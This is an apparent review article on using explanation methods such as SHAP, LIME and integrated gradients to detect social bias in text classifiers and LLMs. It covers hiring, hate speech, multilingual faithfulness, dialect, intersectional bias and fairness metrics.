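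Asking a model to choose between two résumés can give misleading evidence of bias. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), forced choices produced an apparent selection ratio of 0.39 between groups. That would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the format and order of the résumés caused it. Tan and colleagues swapped the order and allowed ties, but their original résumés lacked the extra section found in the marked ones, so a model could choose a marked résumé just because it was more complete. Comparing one marked group with another avoids most of this problem because all of those résumés have the section.

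### Higher salaries for men

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, but most recommended lower pay for the women. Asking the models for reasons did not consistently reduce the bias, but it made them less likely to hire anyone, by 15% with gendered names and 26% with pronouns.

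Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap in a larger experiment. They made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men across all ten combinations of model and role.

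The male and female versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effects, the researchers swapped these descriptions between the versions of 300 résumés. The male descriptions raised the salary in all four models, in both roles. When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models in the recruiter's role, and in only one model in the expert's role.

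The models also wrote short recommendations. Those for women contained more adjectives about warmth and fewer about assertiveness, largely because of the descriptions already in the résumés. The name, title and pronouns alone had a significant effect in only one of 16 comparisons, and that effect was in the opposite direction to the overall pattern. Someone reading the recommendations would therefore be unlikely to notice that the name affected pay. But this is weaker evidence than Karvonen and Marks's, because the models wrote each recommendation in a separate request and were never asked to explain the salary.

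### When the explanations themselves are unequal

A fair decision can come with an unfair explanation. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that rejects two equally qualified candidates but explains the decision carefully to one and curtly to the other. The second candidate would find it harder to challenge the decision or improve their next application.

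In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens studied a related use of language models, turning SHAP scores into prose for the person affected. They used tables of data about loans, jobs, students and law school applicants, not texts. A conventional model predicted an outcome without access to protected attributes such as sex or race. Five language models then received the person's details and the three factors with the largest SHAP scores, and explained the unfavourable decision. The researchers compared the explanations when the protected attributes were visible, hidden or swapped.

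Some explanations sounded reasonable but contradicted the scores. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that employers want more. Women had this amount of experience more often than men, so the model described the effect of the most important factor correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant group differences of this kind.

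Other differences came from the protected attribute itself, and better models showed them too. An assurance that gender and race had played no role appeared in 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. These assurances used up part of the 250-word limit, and explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the factors outside the top three when race was visible, compared with 28.0% when it was hidden. The tone of GPT-4.1's explanations also became less positive about girls' school performance when the researchers labelled the girls as boys.

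Hiding the protected attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone, but did not fix the factual errors and sometimes increased them. In the Saudi data, GPT-4o-mini stated 95.6% of women's details correctly when it could see the protected attributes and 84.2% when it could not.

Van den Bulck and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing the prose with the SHAP scores, not with the model that made the decision. If the scores misrepresent that model, even an accurate summary of them will mislead the reader. For text classifiers, different explanation methods can highlight different words, and a fluent paragraph would also hide this uncertainty in the scores.

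## Which languages, tasks and biases explanation research leaves out

Most evidence so far comes from English text, from toxic comments, hate speech or hiring, and from words that name one group at a time. Several reviews that count studies of explanations help show where coverage is thin, but each counted something different, so their figures can't be added together or compared directly.

### Seven studies in 2022

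For their 2022 review, Balkır and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of research on language processing, for papers that cited a common explanation method and contained the word "fair", "fairness" or "bias". They discarded papers about kinds of bias other than social bias, such as the bias terms in a network's equations. Many of the remaining papers mentioned social bias only as a motivation. The review describes three that used explanations to investigate it: the studies of political tweets, German news and the records of tweet authors. Balkır and colleagues added four studies from outside the search results, including one of their own.

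Five of the seven studies cover only hate speech or abuse, and a sixth, on famous names, covers both toxicity and sentiment. The review's table also lists the German news study under hate speech, although that study classified articles by political leaning. Four studies look for bias related to social groups, two for political bias and one for bias related to names. Almost all use local word scores. Of the three papers from the search, only the one on German news explained more than a few example texts.

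The count is a minimum, because the search covered one archive and missed relevant papers. It is also out of date, because researchers have since studied biographies, court cases, medical notes and job applications, and Wang's team compared word scores with measured bias on thousands of comments. Measuring how much the field has grown would require repeating the search with the same criteria.

Balkır and colleagues listed six obstacles to wider use of explanations in fairness research. Later work has dealt with some of them in part.

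| Obstacle in 2022 | Later work |
|---|---|
| The user chooses which texts to explain, so must already suspect a bias | *UNMASK* and Arcuschin's search generate candidate biases automatically |
| An explanation of one text may not apply to others | Wang's team tested word scores on whole datasets, and *UNMASK* finds patterns that cover many texts |
| Some biases do not come from single words, or reflect real patterns in society | Little progress |
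| People may not recognise a bias when they see it | Small user studies on race and gender, none on dialect |
| Developers can manipulate explanations to hide bias | Wang's team tested models trained with explanation penalties, but none trained to deceive |
| Explanations concern procedures, while fairness metrics concern outcomes | New metrics for procedures, with little use on text so far |

The automatic searches are the clearest advance, because in 2022 an auditor had to decide what to look for. The searches still depend on a language model to propose the candidates. Research has made the least progress on biases that have no obvious word to highlight.

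### Counts by type of data

The strongest evidence that explanation research neglects text comes from medicine, so it may not hold for the field in general. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 studies in which people evaluated the explanations of a working AI system. Of these, 35 used tables of data, 27 images, 12 time series such as heart rate, and only four text. Some studies used more than one type.

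These figures show how often researchers tested explanations on users in healthcare, not how often they explain text classifiers. Healthcare relies heavily on scans and test results, so it is a poor guide to other fields. More importantly, only one of the 82 studies used explanations to audit a model, that is, to check it against standards of fairness, security or privacy. In that study, health experts examined a model's risk calculations and could remove any they considered problematic.

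Other reviews found text well represented, but partly because of how they chose their papers. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) reviewed 89 publications, mostly on predicting patients' future health. Text and electronic health records made up the largest share, but the researchers had also included work on medical coding, which assigns standard codes to patients' records, because predictions from text were so rare.

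*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications on explaining attention-based models, most of which combine several types of data or generate their output. Language was the most common type of data, followed by images. But the review's selection criteria favoured language. Its search required the word "transformer", the name of the network design behind BERT and GPT, which researchers first developed for translation, and it included models that only generate text.

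Explanation research as a whole therefore does not neglect text. However, few studies use explanations of text to investigate bias, and none of these three reviews counted those studies.

### Words in many pieces

Most attribution methods score tokens, and a model whose vocabulary comes mainly from English splits words in other languages into more tokens. Suppose a word contributes 0.6 to a prediction and ranks first as a single token. If the model splits it into four tokens that contribute equally, each scores 0.15, and a filler word that scores 0.2 ranks above them all. Adding the four scores together solves this problem for a simple score, but a test that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens may still keep half a word.

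Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for such effects in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They applied five attribution methods to models trained on one language and to two models trained on about 100. They divided each faithfulness score by that of a random explanation, so a score of 1 means the explanation is no better than a random one. For French, comprehensiveness was 1.51 with a French version of RoBERTa but only 1.06 with its multilingual counterpart, XLM-R, although the two models were about equally accurate.

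Zhao and Aletras link the differences to how the models split words, because more aggressive splitting coincided with larger differences. They conclude that larger multilingual models have less faithful explanations, but they base this on only two multilingual models. The smaller one, a multilingual BERT, did better than French BERT (1.26 against 1.06). Most of the differences disappeared with the soft versions of the faithfulness tests.

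A later study suggests that word splitting is only one factor. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the prediction remained. They compared this with 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, and chance would produce a win rate of 50%.

The win rate of GPT-2's attention scores was 65.4% for Hindi sentiment and 15.8% for French, even though GPT-2 splits Hindi much more finely. This suggests that splitting is not the main problem, but the comparison is hard to interpret because each language had its own dataset. When Basu and Chakraborty translated the same English film reviews into other languages, GPT-2's win rate was 37.6% for French and 34.1% for German, compared with 15.8% and 52.4% on texts originally written in those languages. GPT-2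 was also trained mostly on English, so its predictions in other languages may be poor.

The results also depended on how the researchers removed words. When they replaced the other tokens with tokens from unrelated texts instead of deleting them, Llama 3.1's win rates for Hindi and Chinese fell below 40%. Explanations of English texts also did worse than random selections under deletion in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method. A single faithfulness figure is thus weak evidence that explanations work better in one language than in another.

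### Arabic and rich word forms

A "word" is harder to define in Arabic because conjunctions, prepositions, articles and pronouns attach to the words beside them. "And for the Muslims", for example, is a single written word, *walilmuslimīn*. A list of identity terms that contains only the basic form of "Muslims" would miss it. If an explanation highlights the whole word, the reader can't tell whether the model's output depended on "Muslims", on the attached "for" or on a fragment that matches neither.

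Lamsiyah and Mitkov (2026) point out in *Why Current XAI Is Not Enough for Arabic NLP* that software often changes the text before the model reads it, for example by separating the attached parts of words, standardising the spelling or deleting the marks for short vowels. An explanation displayed on the original text can then highlight something the model never received. Most Arabic writing omits the vowel marks, so the letters *ktb* can mean "he wrote" or "books", and highlighting them does not show which reading the model used.

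Lamsiyah and Mitkov propose tests that change a text's spelling, word division, vowel marks or dialect while preserving its meaning. If the explanation changes a lot, it may depend more on how the text was prepared than on what it says. These tests would also suit bias research, because a classifier that reacts to one written form of a group's name may ignore another.

Their survey found that research on explaining Arabic models mostly covers classification, especially of sentiment, hate speech, fake news and spam, and relies on LIME, SHAP, attention and similar methods. It was not a systematic review, so the seven works it names on sentiment and emotion and the four on hate speech, offensive language and propaganda are representative examples, not totals. It identifies few tests of whether explanations work equally well across dialects or for different target groups. Research on Arabic therefore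 has a similar imbalance to research on English, with fewer studies and the added difficulty of deciding what to highlight.

### Explanations in English for other languages

Companies that moderate text in many languages may want explanations in English for their central staff. In *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026), two generative models labelled texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, quoted the words that supported the label, and wrote an explanation. The quotations were always in the language of the text, and only the explanations varied between that language and English.

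The researchers then masked the quoted words. The table shows the percentage of posts from the HateXplain dataset whose label changed as a result. A higher figure means the quoted words had more influence on the model's label.

| Language of the post | Qwen2.5-7B, same language | Qwen2.5-7B, English | Llama 3.1 8B, same language | Llama 3.1 8B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 71.4 | 52.0 | 88.4 | 67.6 |
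| Hindi | 61.6 | 56.7 | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| Arabic | 64.3 | 53.3 | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| Bengali | 66.8 | 61.3 | 81.0 | 78.8 |

Asking for English lowered the figure in every row and in two other tasks, fact-checking and deciding whether one sentence implies another. Of the 24 comparisons, 19 were statistically significant. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point, so worse performance on the task does not explain the drop. The size of the effect varied a lot. For Llama on hate speech, it was large in Chinese but only one or two points in the other languages.

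When they wrote in English, the models may have chosen different words, ones that make a neat justification but matter less to the prediction. This explanation is more likely than the models quoting fewer words, which would have left masking less to remove. If they had quoted fewer words, the quoted words alone should also have reproduced the label less often, but they reproduced it more often in all 24 comparisons.

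In one Chinese post, the writer used a slur for a group, called them trash and demanded that they leave the city. When Llama explained its label in Chinese, it quoted the slur and the insult, and masking them changed the label from "hate speech" to "offensive". When it explained in English, it left out the slur and quoted the rest, and masking those words did not change the label. Someone reading the English explanation would not learn how much the slur mattered. Banerjee and colleagues recommend auditing explanations in the language of the text and treating English versions as summaries.

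The texts were machine translations of English originals. Bilingual annotators checked 50 per language, but translation can tone down slang and insults, so posts written by native speakers might give different results.

Many people also mix languages within a sentence. *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English* (Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid, 2026) had ten participants assess three explanation techniques for a misogyny classifier of such texts. They tried to predict the classifier's output and marked the words that justified their predictions. Integrated gradients came out as more consistent and plausible, but with ten participants this is a first indication at most.

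*X-MuTeST*, by Koppula, Chirra and colleagues, provides human rationales for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English, similar to HateXplain's rationales for English. Researchers can now use these to test plausibility in Hindi and Telugu too. Testing for bias also requires texts that differ only in the group they mention, which *Multilingual HateCheck* and *SEAHateCheck* supply for some languages.

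### Biases without a word to score

A list of identity terms works best when a text names one group openly, and dialect doesn't name a group. Suppose ten dialect spellings and phrases in a comment each raise its toxicity score by 0.05. Together they add 0.5, enough to get many comments flagged, but none of the ten would stand out in a list of word scores. An auditor could add up their effects only after deciding which features belong to the dialect.

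Even measuring this bias requires knowing which texts are in the dialect. The team that found high false positive rates for African American English relied on a tool for recognising it, which other researchers had built by matching the locations of tweets with US census data on race. An audit of another dialect needs a comparable tool. Balkır and colleagues note that this is one reason more studies examine texts about a group than texts by its members. They also warn that inferring people's backgrounds from their writing raises concerns about privacy and consent.

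A list of identity terms can also miss implied meaning. "People like that never want to work" may be an obvious attack on immigrants in one discussion and a complaint about managers in another, but it contains no identity term to score or swap. If a classifier misses the attack, an auditor who selects texts by their identity terms will not count the mistake. Neutral details can also identify a group without naming it, as languages and hobbies did in the Singapore résumés.

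Word scores can mislead moderators about reclaimed slurs. When members of a group use a slur among themselves in a friendly way, a classifier may wrongly flag the comment, and an explanation will correctly highlight the slur. A moderator who doesn't know this usage will probably conclude that the classifier was right. Lamsiyah and Mitkov add that an offensive word may be a quotation, or may be offensive only in some dialects or when aimed at certain people.

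Some of the best studies don't cover reclaimed slurs. Wang's team, for example, left out comments with slurs. This omission matters because Wang and Song traced most of one model's false alarms about Black people to reclaimed slurs.

Combinations of groups cause a different problem. Take an invented classifier that wrongly flags harmless comments at these rates:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
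| Black | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| White | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Average | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The classifier is five times as likely to flag a harmless comment about Black women as one about Black men. But if every combination of gender and ethnicity is equally common, comparing women with men shows no gap, and neither does comparing Black with white people. Wang's team would have missed this difference because they kept only comments that mention a single group. Two genders, six ethnic groups and three religions already make 36 combinations, and some will have too few texts for a reliable error rate.

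Word scores can hide bias against a combination of identities. If "Black" and "women" raise the toxicity score by 0.6 only when they occur together, Shapley values give each word 0.3. Each word would also get 0.3 if it raised the score by that much on its own, so readers can't tell from these values that the bias is specific to Black women. Some hiring studies vary race and gender together, but they compare decisions, not word scores.

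Other biases come from the training method rather than the text. Differential privacy is a training technique that limits what can be learned from a model about any one person's data. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and Balkır and colleagues cite evidence that the loss is largest for under-represented groups. Explaining individual predictions would not show that the training method was responsible.

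A model can also be biased without making a statistical mistake. If most nurses in a country are women, "she" is evidence that a biography describes a nurse, and it will remain so in new data. Methods that search for accidental correlations may therefore not flag this correlation. Word scores can show that the model uses "she", but people have to decide whether the model should.

### Dividing a fairness gap among its causes

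Most methods in this field explain a prediction, and auditors must draw their own conclusions about fairness. A more direct approach is to explain the unfairness itself. In work described by Balkır and colleagues, Tom Begley and others extended Shapley values in 2020 to divide a model's overall unfairness among its input features.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and postcode, and its approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for one group than for another. The gap would be 8 points if the model used only income, 14 if it used only postcode, and zero if it used neither. Income adds 8 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 7. Postcode adds 14 or 12, so its share is 13. The two shares add up to the gap of 20, and the bank knows that postcode deserves more attention.

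This works because every applicant has the same two features, but texts have no fixed set of features. The third word is "gay" in one comment and "the" in another, so averaging the third word's contribution across comments would be meaningless. Using every word in the vocabulary as a feature would create tens of thousands of features, most of them absent from any given text, and would ignore word order.

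In 2022, Balkır and colleagues called the extension to text an open problem, and no standard solution seems to have emerged since. *UNMASK* may offer a starting point, because its yes-or-no patterns could serve as columns in a table. However, *UNMASK* did not divide a fairness gap among these patterns, and the total would leave out any bias that they miss.

### Fair procedures and fair results

Balkır and colleagues compare the distinction between procedural and outcome fairness to the one between disparate treatment and disparate impact in anti-discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact means applying a rule that harms one group more than another, whatever the rule's purpose. A classifier can do either without doing the other.

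There are good arguments both for comparing error rates across groups and for examining a classifier's reasons. Removing a harmless comment harms the person who wrote it, whatever the classifier's reasons, and error rates measure that harm directly. But error rates that are equal on one set of comments may not be equal on another. A classifier that penalises mentions of one group and overlooks insults to another could look balanced until the mix of comments changes.

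Researchers usually test procedural fairness by checking whether a model uses words such as "she" or "Muslim". Balkır and colleagues object that this makes ignoring the group the goal. Critics have long attacked this idea, known as fairness through unawareness, in other areas of machine learning. A model can infer the group from other details, such as an applicant's college. Hiding group words can also make the results less equal, as it did for the occupation classifier trained on gender-neutral biographies.

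A hate speech classifier should not ignore the group mentioned in a text, because the label depends on who the target is. A low score for "Muslims" in "I hate Muslims" could therefore mean that the classifier is working badly.

Researchers have since proposed better definitions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed more than 300 publications and suggest a common principle. If two people are alike in everything relevant to the task, their explanations should not depend on their group:

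P(*E* | relevant features, group *a*) = P(*E* | relevant features, group *b*)

Here *E* is the explanation. Their example is a pair of loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get the loan, so the outcome is fair. But the explanations show that debt counts more heavily against one applicant, and income counts more in favour of the other. If both later took on the same extra debt, the model might reject only one of them.

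The survey covers several metrics of this kind, including ones that compare SHAP scores between groups. Popoola and Sheppard developed some of them themselves, including one for combinations of groups. The principle is harder to apply to text than to loans, because someone must decide which features are relevant. In a hate speech classifier, the target group is relevant, and dialect may be needed to recognise a friendly use of a slur. Holding such features fixed could hide the differences an auditor is looking for.

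Popoola and Sheppard also argue that people in every group should be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it. They know of no metric that measures this. Two users could receive equally accurate lists of highlighted words, but the list would be of little use to a user who can't read the language it is written in.

### Explanations in practice

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people from industry and five academics, held between December 2023 and September 2024. They had worked on tasks such as hate speech detection, résumé matching and insurance claims. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. These are largely the methods that dominate the research, so the range used in practice seems about as narrow.

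Eleven of the 15 said that the methods did not meet their needs. Many found it hard to judge whether an explanation was good, because they had no agreed measures and no correct explanations to compare it with. Others mentioned slow calculations, poorly maintained software and uncertainty about what the EU's AI Act requires. Some said that useful explanations were harder to get for texts in languages other than English, and attributed this to a shortage of good data.

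Several participants wanted explanations mainly to win clients' trust, comply with regulations or correct a model's errors. The study's list of motivations does not include bias or fairness, although one participant spoke of accountability and another of the models' impact. Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven participants, an extra feature for five and neither for three.

The sample is too small to show how common these views are. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in explanations. All the interviews were in English. The missing motive still matters for bias research. A team that uses word scores to reassure a client will tend to explain typical predictions, and may never look at the harmless comments about minorities that a biased classifier gets wrong.
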